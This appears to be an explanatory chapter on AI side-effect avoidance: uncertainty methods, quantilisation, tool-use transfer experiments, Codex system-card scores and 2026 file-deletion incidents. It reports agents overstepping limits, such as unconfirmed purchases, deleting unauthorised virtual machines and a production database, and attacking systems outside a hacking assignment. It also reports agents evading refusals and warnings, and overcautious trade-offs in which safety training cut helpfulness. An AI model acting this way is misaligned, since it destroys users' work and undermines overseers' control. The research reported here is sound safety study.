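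One method they discussed is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every rule that fits its data, acts only when they all give the same answer, and otherwise asks. Suppose the file agent had kept all five rules that fitted its training. It could delete an old duplicate without asking, because every rule allows that. It would ask about this morning's worthless log, because three of the rules forbid deleting it. If the user said to delete the log, the agent would discard those three. The remaining two give different answers about overwriting the only backup, so the agent would ask again, and the user's answer would leave only the rule about what the user would object to.

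KWIK learning can guarantee no serious mistakes, but only if the correct rule is among those the learner starts with. If all its rules classify files made by programs as replaceable, all of them will misclassify the encryption key, and the agent will delete it without asking. In 2016, efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, such as a short list. A variant that doesn't require a correct rule may need a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of features.

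Other methods estimate uncertainty without listing rules. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one in, say, 95% of cases. But it relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Taylor and colleagues considered a 5% error rate too high when one mistake could be disastrous. They also noted that the agent's own behaviour can change what it encounters, much as a spam filter leads spammers to rewrite their messages.

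Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, took a related approach to the CoinRun game, in which agents had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Its method, ACE, looks for different goals that would explain the same training and uses unlabelled data from the new setting to extend the right one. *CoinRun* presents ACE as having solved the problem. Fortune (2023) reported that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it settled on the right goal, although Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. Fifty examples are easy to collect in a game, but a file agent's first mistake with an encryption key may be permanent, so it would have to leave unfamiliar files alone while it collected examples.

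Asking people also uses up their attention, which is why Yudkowsky objected to relying on it, and they may not be able to tell what the right answer is. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes a novel by plagiarising and rewording another one, which is easier to do than to detect. One proposal was to have the system write a report that helps people judge each action, but Taylor and colleagues did not know what such a report should contain when designers haven't thought of every way the system might misbehave.

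### Training on the measure's mistakes

In adversarial training, designers search for cases that a measure gets wrong, label them correctly and retrain it on them. Taylor and colleagues noted that these cases are often so strange that people find them hard to label, and that neural networks trained on many of them still had other weaknesses. As with other training for caution, designers also need to include harmless cases, or the measure may learn to flag almost anything strange.

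Designers can also collect new labels as the agent's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final true score by β × d × ln k. Ten rounds would add 2.3 × β × d, and a hundred would add only twice as much. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and retraining does not reduce the effect of random errors. An agent already in use may also do damage between rounds.

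### Limiting the search

Another option is to make the agent search less hard, as in Taylor's quantilisation, where an agent chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of its possible actions instead of taking the best one. In the example where all plans are equally harmful, this limits the average underrating to about 2.7, however many plans the agent compares. Always taking the best of a million plans would raise it to 4.9.

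A quantiliser gives up the best plans, and designers have to choose the set of actions from which it takes the top 1%. They need a set in which a random action is safe and an action from the top 1% is likely to do the task. Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent with the right limit on its optimisation can do better than an uninformed one, even with little information about what people want. But they noted that any such limit reduces how useful an AI can be.

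### Whether better models generalise better

Optimists can reply that the predictor of harm will improve along with the agent. A more capable model has learned what encryption keys and backup settings are for, so they may not be as new to it as they would be to a small model. In the detector example, suppose a better model raised the average score of harmful changes from 2 to 4. With a cutoff of 2, the agent would make 0.5 harmful changes and refuse 22 harmless ones. With the weaker detector, it had to refuse 490 harmless changes to make as few harmful ones.

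Gao and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Larger reward models reached higher true scores and had a smaller β, so further optimisation did less damage. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their highest true scores after almost the same amount of optimisation, with a similar gap between the true score and the reward model's score. But the researchers compared only these two sizes. They also thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

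The optimistic reply could be tested directly by training predictors of several sizes on the same human judgements, leaving out some kinds of object and action entirely, such as anything involving keys or backup settings. Each predictor would then be tested on the omitted cases, with its cutoff set so that all the predictors rejected the same share of harmless changes. If larger predictors missed fewer harms, that would be evidence that they generalise better, not just that they reject more changes.

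The test would also have to include search. An agent as capable as the predictor would search 10, 1,000 and then 100,000 plans for the one the predictor rated safest, and people would examine the selected plans. If larger predictors still missed fewer harms in those plans, the optimists would have good evidence. If larger predictors did better only on randomly chosen plans, their predictions of harm would be more accurate in general, but their errors would be no harder to find through search.

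## Experiments on transfer in tool-using language models

Researchers have run part of this test on language-model agents that have no separate predictor of harm. They teach a model to use one set of tools carefully, then give it tools it has never seen. The results help show whether the model learned a rule about particular commands or about consequences, two of the possibilities for the file agent.

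### EffectWorld

The most direct experiment is EffectWorld, a simulated office in which Kovalenko and Redchych trained and tested small models. The model works as an assistant with 18 tools for managing contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. The designers labelled every tool with one of four effects, each of which has a rule:

| Effect | What the tool does | Office example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
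| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs | Find the date of next Friday | Don't use it for something already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

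The labels work as a hand-written impact measure with four levels. The last two levels differ in the consequences of the action. Sending an email, for example, only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

A program called a replay verifier reruns the agent's recorded tool calls on a fresh copy of the office and compares them with the labels. If a user asks the agent to cancel Thursday's meeting, the agent should find the meeting, propose cancelling it, wait for the user to confirm and then delete it. If the delete call comes before the confirmation, the verifier records an unconfirmed destructive action. It also records actions that the agent wrongly repeats, such as creating the same meeting twice, and changes to data that the agent didn't read first. All of this follows from the labels and the order of events, so no person or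 other model has to grade the run.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate correct runs of about 3,000 office tasks, along with 15,000 public examples of tool use. The model's instructions stated the main rules, including that it should confirm before any irreversible action. But the tool descriptions didn't label which actions were irreversible, so the model had to work that out for itself.

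They then ran three tests. The first used new examples of the nine kinds of office task from training. The second, harder test added eight new kinds of task and six irrelevant tools to the same office. The third moved the model to an online shop, where it could search for products, place and cancel orders, and request refunds. The shop's 17 tools shared no names, inputs or types of object with the office tools, but the instructions were the same.

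| Test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after | Careless actions per 100 tasks before | Careless actions per 100 tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 498 | 53% | 99% | 19 | About 0 |
| Harder office tasks | 775 | 52% | 82% | 15 | 0.4 |
| Unseen shop | 547 | 74% | 83% | 1.3 | 4.4 |

Careless actions in the office include every breach the verifier records, while those in the shop include only unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, which rose from 7 to 24. A run with any breach counts as a failure, so the success rates partly reflect caution.

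In the shop, the worst result was on tasks where the user wanted to buy something. Success on these fell from 75% to 32%, a drop that the overall success rate obscures. Each version of the model that Kovalenko and Redchych trained, including this one, paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. In one run, a model made a properly confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more because the user was dissatisfied with the wording of its answer.

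The model also failed on some of the harder office tasks. Although instructed to ask when information was missing, it never asked which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant. When a user wanted to reply to someone who had never emailed them, the trained model usually sent an email anyway, and success fell from 74% to 19%. Its training had included neither situation.

### What the habit was tied to

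Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that a model that never sees the labels learns to associate confirming with tool names. The results fit this explanation, since the model stayed careful on new kinds of office task, where the tools were familiar, and became careless in the shop, where they were not. But the shop's tools also had different inputs, acted on different objects and moved money. The experiment therefore shows that the habit was tied to the office tools, but not that it depended on their names. Renaming the office tools and changing nothing else would test this.

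*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested whether a model's ability to use a tool, rather than its caution, transfers when the tool is renamed. It replaced the name of a price-lookup tool with a meaningless code. After 200 steps of training on examples, a model kept only 32% of the accuracy it had with the original name, and it still called the old name in 38% of cases. Without that training, the model kept 70% of its accuracy and called the old name in under 2% of cases. Training on examples can therefore tie a model's behaviour to a tool's name. A version trained with 40 steps of reinforcement learning kept 82%, which suggests that the training method matters too.

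Training in the office also weakened caution that the model already had in the shop, which is worse than a failure to transfer. The untrained model often sent office emails without asking, but it nearly always asked before it spent money. This may be because training made the model act more directly in general. In the shop, its output fell from 336 to 121 tokens per task, and it made fewer unnecessary calls. The model can be brief in the same way with any tool, but to know when to confirm, it has to recognise which actions are serious.

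Two variations on the training data support this explanation. When Kovalenko and Redchych added examples in which the right tool was missing and the model should decline the request, unconfirmed actions in the shop rose from 24 to 42. They then tried examples in which a tool seemed relevant but couldn't do the job. The model learned to decline such requests about as reliably as it had before any training, but unconfirmed actions rose to 64. Practice at deciding whether a tool fitted the request seems to have made the model quicker to act once it found one that did.

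Kovalenko and Redchych saw the same pattern in three other small models, whose unconfirmed actions in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the shopping tasks, so they had few chances to place an order without asking.

The experiment has other limits. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, the training covered one small office, and the main results come from a single training run. The rules were in the prompt throughout, so the excellent office results don't show that the models would stay careful without a reminder. In the shop, the models ignored a rule they had just been given. The scripted user could also mistake an ordinary statement, such as "the file should arrive shortly", for a question. It may therefore have confirmed actions that a model had never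 proposed, in which case the true number of unconfirmed actions would be higher.

### Adding labels and examples of mistakes

In case the model couldn't tell which new tools were destructive, Kovalenko and Redchych put the effect labels into the tool descriptions. They also used alternative names for the office tools in a third of the training runs. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. The share of purchases that the model made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, still well short of the untrained model's success rate on those tasks. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear how much each one contributed.

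Labels did even less for models with no special training in using them. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled the 128 functions in part of a widely used test of tool use, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They ran each function in a simulator to see what it changed, then had two people and two language models judge which changes were destructive. Adding the labels to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models. The number of destructive calls that the task did not require went from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 256 to 301 for the open model Qwen3-8B.

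That experiment provided labels but no rule for using them, while the main EffectWorld experiment gave the model rules but no labels. Neither study gave a large model both, so a clear instruction to confirm every action labelled destructive might still work, but only if the labels were accurate. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that software providers offer to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It estimated that 70% of the destructive tools had neither a warning label nor a built-in confirmation step, with a wide margin of error (43% to 88%) because of the sample.

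Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether a model learns more from seeing mistakes. They built about 7,600 pairs, each with a good and a bad next step at the same point in a task. In some pairs, the good step proposed a deletion and the bad one carried it out immediately. They took the model they had already trained on good examples and trained it further with three methods that make the bad step less likely. A control model got the same amount of extra training on good examples alone.

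| Further training | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | 84% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood training | 63% | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71% | 16 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 67% | 5 |

None of these methods raised success on any of the unfamiliar tests. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, led to slightly fewer unconfirmed actions than the original model took, but it lowered success by 17 percentage points.

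Further runs cast doubt on whether the examples of careless actions caused even the smaller improvements. About a thousand of the pairs were unrelated to confirmation and only discouraged the model from refusing to use tools. Unlikelihood training on those pairs alone also gave 16 unconfirmed actions. Training on the other pairs, including the ones about confirmation, gave 23, almost the same as the control. Negative preference optimisation gave 53 when Kovalenko and Redchych repeated it with a different random seed. These counts are so small and unstable that only the result for direct preference optimisation looks like a real gain in caution.

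### Why caution may transfer less well than ability

The office and the shop differed in many ways. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026). They trained one copy of an agent to imitate a teacher that did its tasks safely and another to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. They then measured how much each copy's behaviour differed from its teacher's, on training tasks and on new ones.

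In one experiment, the one-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 learned from GPT-5.2 how to manage customer records. The safe teacher notified the user before saving personal information and warned of invalid email addresses. In another experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated drone, and the safe teacher kept out of forbidden areas.

| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
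|---|---|---|
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Drone, safe teacher | 0.6 | 145 |
| Drone, unsafe teacher | 0.3 | 25 |

Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe ones were much harder to imitate on new tasks. The imitation error includes any difference from the teacher, harmful or not, so some of it may come from agents that were too cautious.

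Slutzky and colleagues' explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. If a drone's destination moves by a metre, the direct route hardly changes. But a safe route may have to switch to the other side of a forbidden area. They proved a version of this for a simple mathematical system that has to withstand disturbances. They defined sensitivity as the most that the ideal behaviour can change for a given change in the task, and showed that under certain conditions:

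sensitivity with safety ≥ α³ / (a × (2 + 4b²/r)) × sensitivity without safety

Here a measures how strongly the system's present state carries over to the next step, b how strongly actions affect the state, and r how heavily actions are penalised. α is at most 1 and depends on how these properties align. If α, b and r are all 1 and a is 0.1, safe behaviour is at least 1.7 times as sensitive. If a is 0.25, the formula guarantees only a factor of 0.67, so it doesn't show that safety is harder. In simulations, however, the factor was always above 1.

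If this explanation applies to language models, adding more tasks of the same kind will help only slowly, because the agent needs examples on both sides of every such switch. Slutzky and colleagues suggested looking for ways to describe tasks that make the relationship simpler, which EffectWorld's labels attempt to do. With a label, the decision to confirm depends on one word instead of everything the model knows about refunds.

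Some kinds of safety do transfer well. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up a defence using 55 file-system tasks and tested it on eight other sets of tools, including databases, shopping sites and Reddit. Harmful requests that attackers spread over several messages succeeded in 41% to 63% of cases without the defence and in at most 7% with it. The agent in these tests had to recognise a harmful goal, which may look much the same whatever the tools, whereas the agent in EffectWorld had to notice that one step towards a user's innocent goal was irreversible.

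### Safety training followed by training for helpfulness

Even if caution carries over to new tools, later training could erase it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space. Another language model scores each run's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

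Plaut used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each of three repetitions, he trained them on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. He scored the test runs with a different grader from the one used in training, so that a model would be less likely to score well just by learning one grader's quirks.

All four models began with what Plaut called a "bias for action". One of them, told that a patient needed a larger dose of a diabetes drug, guessed the new dose and entered it in her records. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be. Plaut then trained the models again, this time only for helpfulness, and calculated how much of the safety remained:

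persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training, 1.3 after helpfulness training, and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is (2.3 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. The actual average was 84% at both training strengths Plaut tried. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains remained after safety training.

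Persistence through further training is different from transfer to new situations. The file agent that avoids the delete command could keep that habit through years of training and still overwrite the only backup. An agent could also learn a broad rule about irreversible changes, apply it correctly to new tools and then lose it in the next round of training. Plaut's test tasks were new to the models, so the safety training did transfer to some extent. But he split a single benchmark at random, so the two halves probably contained similar tools, and he did not report results for unfamiliar tools separately.

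The lasting effect may also have been a general reluctance to act. Across all of Plaut's training schemes, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and one measure accounted for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once produced the same trade-off, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. A model that had learned to recognise dangerous steps should have become safer without losing so much helpfulness. Plaut also could not rule out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make any earlier training look durable.

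### Tests of larger models

The models in these transfer experiments are far smaller than the ones companies now deploy. Large models can probably identify a refund as hard to reverse whatever the tool is called, so tool names may affect their behaviour less. This is difficult to test because developers rarely disclose which tools a model was trained to use. Most benchmarks measure how often large models cause unwanted changes, but don't report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar tools.

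*CAREFUL-Bench* resembles the EffectWorld setting because it includes a scripted user who can answer when a model asks for permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 6 with every such action confirmed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in none of its 178. The users had requested these actions and no rule told the models to confirm them, so the models weren't disobeying anyone, but the results show that they don't ask permission by default. In the standard version of the leaderboard, a model that stops to ask fails that part of the task because the user never replies.

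The same benchmark includes conversations in which a function the model needs is missing. Some open models that used the right function when it was available called a destructive one instead when it was missing. xLAM-2-3B made 17 destructive calls that the task did not require on the ordinary tasks, and 129 in the same number of conversations with a missing function.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 44 tasks in realistic copies of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. With full instructions, the models completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took a harmful action in 7% to 33% of the safety tests. More capable models were not consistently safer. Opus had the highest success rate and tied for the highest rate of harmful actions among models running in the same software. The safety tests were designed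 to provoke mistakes, so harmful actions could be less common in everyday work.

The study also tested the models without documentation for the services, which comes closer to giving them unfamiliar tools. In the software common to all six, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 0% and 4%, but the success rate also fell, to between 0% and 8%. The models did little harm mainly because they rarely worked out how to use the services. A low rate of damage with new tools is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the model can also use them competently.

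Some of the mistakes in *ClawsBench* seem to come from applying a rule in the wrong place rather than lacking one. In one task, a legal document said not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this, but its instructions also told it to ignore commands hidden in documents. It treated the legal warning as one of those commands and changed all five contracts. When asked to tidy an inbox once, Opus set up more than 23 permanent filters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes simpler failures, such as Gemini 3 Flash publicly releasing an internal analysis without checking first.

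An agent's results on one safety benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its results on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran twelve models on four of them. The four rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. The benchmarks covered different risks, so a model may really be safer in one respect than another, but even then, careful behaviour on one benchmark gives a developer little basis for expecting it on another.

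## Coding agents trained not to destroy users' data

Outside researchers who test large models, as in *ClawsBench*, rarely know what careful behaviour the developers trained. OpenAI has published some of this information for Codex, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer or in the cloud. OpenAI has described how it used reward to train Codex not to destroy users' work, and has scored a series of models on how well they learned this.

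### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, says that requests as simple as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI also found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the task.

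Suppose a user asks the agent to rename a function throughout a project, then fixes a bug in one of the files while the agent is working. The agent returns to that file and finds text it didn't write. If it treats the new text as an error, it may restore the version it remembers and erase the user's fix. It could instead leave the edit in place and continue, or stop and ask.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a second model playing the user. While the agent worked, this simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. The reward amounts to a hand-written impact measure that covers one kind of change. A bonus for leaving the edits alone favours the same behaviour as an equal penalty for reverting them, because only the difference in reward between the two outcomes matters.

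The simulated user solves a problem from the Atari experiments, which ran short of examples once the agent had learned to be careful, because it can create new conflicts however careful the agent becomes. But the reward, as OpenAI described it, depends only on what happens to the user's edits. It would not penalise the agent for deleting an old folder that the simulated user had never touched.

In addition to this training, OpenAI added instructions to the Codex software telling the model to raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

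### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four models' scores on this test and on a harder one. In the harder test, the agent has done a long task in a workspace that also contains a user's changes, and it must undo its own work without disturbing the user's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

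| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Long tasks: preserving the user's work | Long tasks: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the second, which is the pattern expected from narrow learning. As in the file-agent example, its training was consistent with several rules. The second test is evidence against two of them, because an agent that had learned either never to revert anything or to protect whatever the user had written would have left the user's work intact. The scores fit a narrower habit better, in which the agent works around edits it encounters while doing other work but is less careful when its task is to undo changes.

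This was not a controlled experiment, though, because the two models differ in other ways and GPT-5.2-Codex may have had some of the same training. OpenAI did not report how many tasks the tests contained, so chance could explain part of the fall from 0.18 to 0.08. GPT-5.3-Codex was also worse at undoing its own work, which suggests that it handled long clean-ups badly in general. A controlled experiment would train two copies of one model, only one of them with the simulated user, and give both copies both tests.

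OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 on the situation where its models had been failing. Agents had to revert their own changes after long tasks while protecting simulated user work that nobody had pointed out to them. Perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, but preservation of the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Preservation had improved more with the previous model.

The two long-task scores can be combined if both are shares of runs and a reversion counts as perfect only when the user's work survives. On that reading, GPT-5.4 Thinking fully undid its own work in about a third of the runs in which it spared the user's, while GPT-5.5 did so in about nine out of ten. The older model seems to have often spared the user's work by undoing too little. In the runs where GPT-5.5 spared the user's work, it was better at telling that work from its own, but it damaged the user's work in the other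 43% of runs.

Because this test closely resembles the added training, the improvement is weak evidence about behaviour in other situations. A second study in the same card used more varied material. OpenAI took records of its employees' coding sessions, stopped each partway through, and had both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue from there with simulated tools. Another model then looked for misbehaviour in the continuations.

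In ordinary sessions, GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely than its predecessor to act as though existing work was its own, even though OpenAI had just trained it to separate its own work from the user's. One possible reason is that the training taught it to recognise edits that appear during a task, which would not help with files that were there from the start. GPT-5.5 also more often ignored users' limits on what code it could change, and more often took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all incidents of all three kinds were minor.

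### GPT-5.6 and actions nobody requested

The scores from before July 2026 also reflect both training and prompting. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging them to be careful. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently and to avoid overwriting users' data even when it wasn't given those prompts.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family's three models, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for a recent version of GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on this measure, so OpenAI also measured how often a model both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on this second measure. The small drop in avoidance from GPT-5.5 to Sol could be due to the missing prompts,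 the push for independence or chance.

Avoiding overwrites is only one part of staying within a request. When OpenAI repeated its study of employees' coding sessions, Sol took more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4, severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and found the effect stronger when the instructions emphasised persistence.

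The rates are low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison covering 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the monitoring model flagged Sol at severity 3 in 73 tasks (0.135%). OpenAI had reported 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April, but it has since changed its categories, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

OpenAI also traced such behaviour to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything no one has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden. This treats a user's instructions as a blacklist, which has the weakness Arbital described for lists of forbidden effects.

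In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

### The file deletions of July 2026

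*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that three developers publicly described losing data within a week of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos lost a production database, which holds live data. Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups.

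Lemos had asked for a small set of test data so that he could try out an application on his own computer, according to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). Sol produced it and tested the application, then began deleting data without being asked. It could not restore the database, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

Such posts are weak evidence about how often this happens or what causes it. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, cautioned that a few users' accounts do not prove that the model alone was at fault. Users had also complained about earlier models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported asking Codex with GPT-5.4 to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. According to the user, it began deleting files across the whole drive, and about 700 gigabytes were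 lost.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. The company had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under three conditions:

- The user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a barrier that limits which files it can reach) or auto-review (a second model that checks risky commands).
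- The model tried to change a setting called $HOME, which normally points to the user's personal folder, so that it would point to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

Command-line tools make this kind of mistake easy. For example, if an agent changes the value of $HOME, the new value may apply only in that command session. If the agent then runs a command in another session to delete the folder $HOME points to, the command will use the old value and erase the user's documents.

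Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said it happened "extremely rarely". Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the longer statement, in which he promised to change the model's standing instructions, guide more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the software around the model. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), OpenAI had fixed the fault by 20 August.

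### Wrong predictions and wrong measures

An agent can destroy data because it wrongly predicts what a command will do, or because its acquired measure gives too little weight to a loss it correctly predicts. According to Sottiaux, the $HOME deletions happened because the model wrongly expected to remove a temporary folder. Even an agent with a perfect measure of impact would have approved the command if it had made the same prediction.

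Models from Anthropic have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a model that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and erased it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8 wiped a home folder because of a clash between variables.

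The virtual machine case looks more like a wrong impact measure, or at least a wrong view of what the user had allowed. The user had named machines 1, 2 and 3, and Sol deliberately chose others. It may not have predicted that someone would lose unsaved work, but forcing the removal of a working copy skips a check meant to prevent that loss.

The lost database is harder to classify. Nobody had asked Sol to clean up, so it overstepped its task whatever it believed about the data. If it thought it was removing the test records it had just created, it also made a wrong prediction. If it knew the database was live, its impact measure was badly wrong.

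The two faults may produce the same behaviour. Suppose that clearing a temporary folder is worth 1 point, losing the home folder is worth minus 100,000, and the command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the wrong folder.

| Agent | Chance it gives to a mistake | Loss it gives to the home folder | Expected loss it calculates | Runs the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | No |
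| Wrong prediction | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Wrong measure | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | Yes |

Both faulty agents run the command, but they need different remedies. The second agent needs to better understand the commands it runs. Training it to mind deletions more would do little good, because it already gives the home folder its full value. The third agent already understands the command, so teaching it more about computers would not help. A sandbox protects the user from both agents because it blocks the deletion regardless of their beliefs or goals.

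The distinction is less clear when an agent can check before it acts. Suppose it can display the folder's location first, for a penalty of 0.01 points. Even the agent with the wrong prediction should do so, since by its own estimate the check would save 0.1 points. An agent that gives the home folder its full value should skip the check only if it puts the chance of a mistake below 1 in 10 million. So if Sol deleted folders without checking, it was either extremely overconfident or not concerned enough about the possible loss. An honest mistake could therefore still reflect a poor measure. The model may also have followed a habit of tidying up without weighing anything.

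Developers could separate the two faults by replaying an incident and telling the model, just before the deletion, exactly what its command would erase. A model that had wrongly predicted the command's effect should then stop. If it continued, its measure would be at fault. The model's own explanation afterwards is weaker evidence, because it may not accurately describe why the model acted.

### Tests of GPT-6 Astra outside its training

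OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than Sol. Its training included many varied examples of how the company's principles apply, meant to develop judgement that carries over to new situations. On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how the tests relate to that aim and which tests it had built after training ended.

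A good result on a test that did not exist during training is better evidence of generalisation than the GPT-5.5 scores were, because the test cannot have shaped the model. OpenAI identified two such tests. In one, a second model has just refused one of the agent's commands as unsafe, and the agent fails if it tries something similar or looks for a way round the refusal. In the other, the agent encounters a warning or an access error in its environment.

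A third test uses hacking exercises in which the agent must break into an assigned system and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI chose extremely hard exercises and planted another copy of the flag in a system outside the assignment. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved during similar exercises. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but OpenAI did not build training tasks to match this test.

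| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command (built after training) | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings (built after training) | Looking for another way to do what the warning blocked | 64% | 19% |
| Planted flag | Attacking the system outside the assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks | Taking a destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
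| Office tasks | Any unwanted outcome, including unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The first three rows show the models at their maximum reasoning effort, and none of the results reflect the additional safeguards that protect users in practice. The office tasks involved email, messaging, sales and similar software. OpenAI deliberately made them tricky, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely.

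These are large improvements, and the first two tests are the best evidence in OpenAI's cards that restraint can carry over to situations a model did not train on. But they concern scope more than destruction. Only one row measures destructive actions, and OpenAI did not list the office tasks among those it built after training. The new tests also may not be very different from training, since Astra had already practised respecting many kinds of boundary.

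The results also don't show which part of the training worked. OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. It also strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Path to Astra*. Astra is more capable than Sol too, so it may predict the effects of its actions better. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

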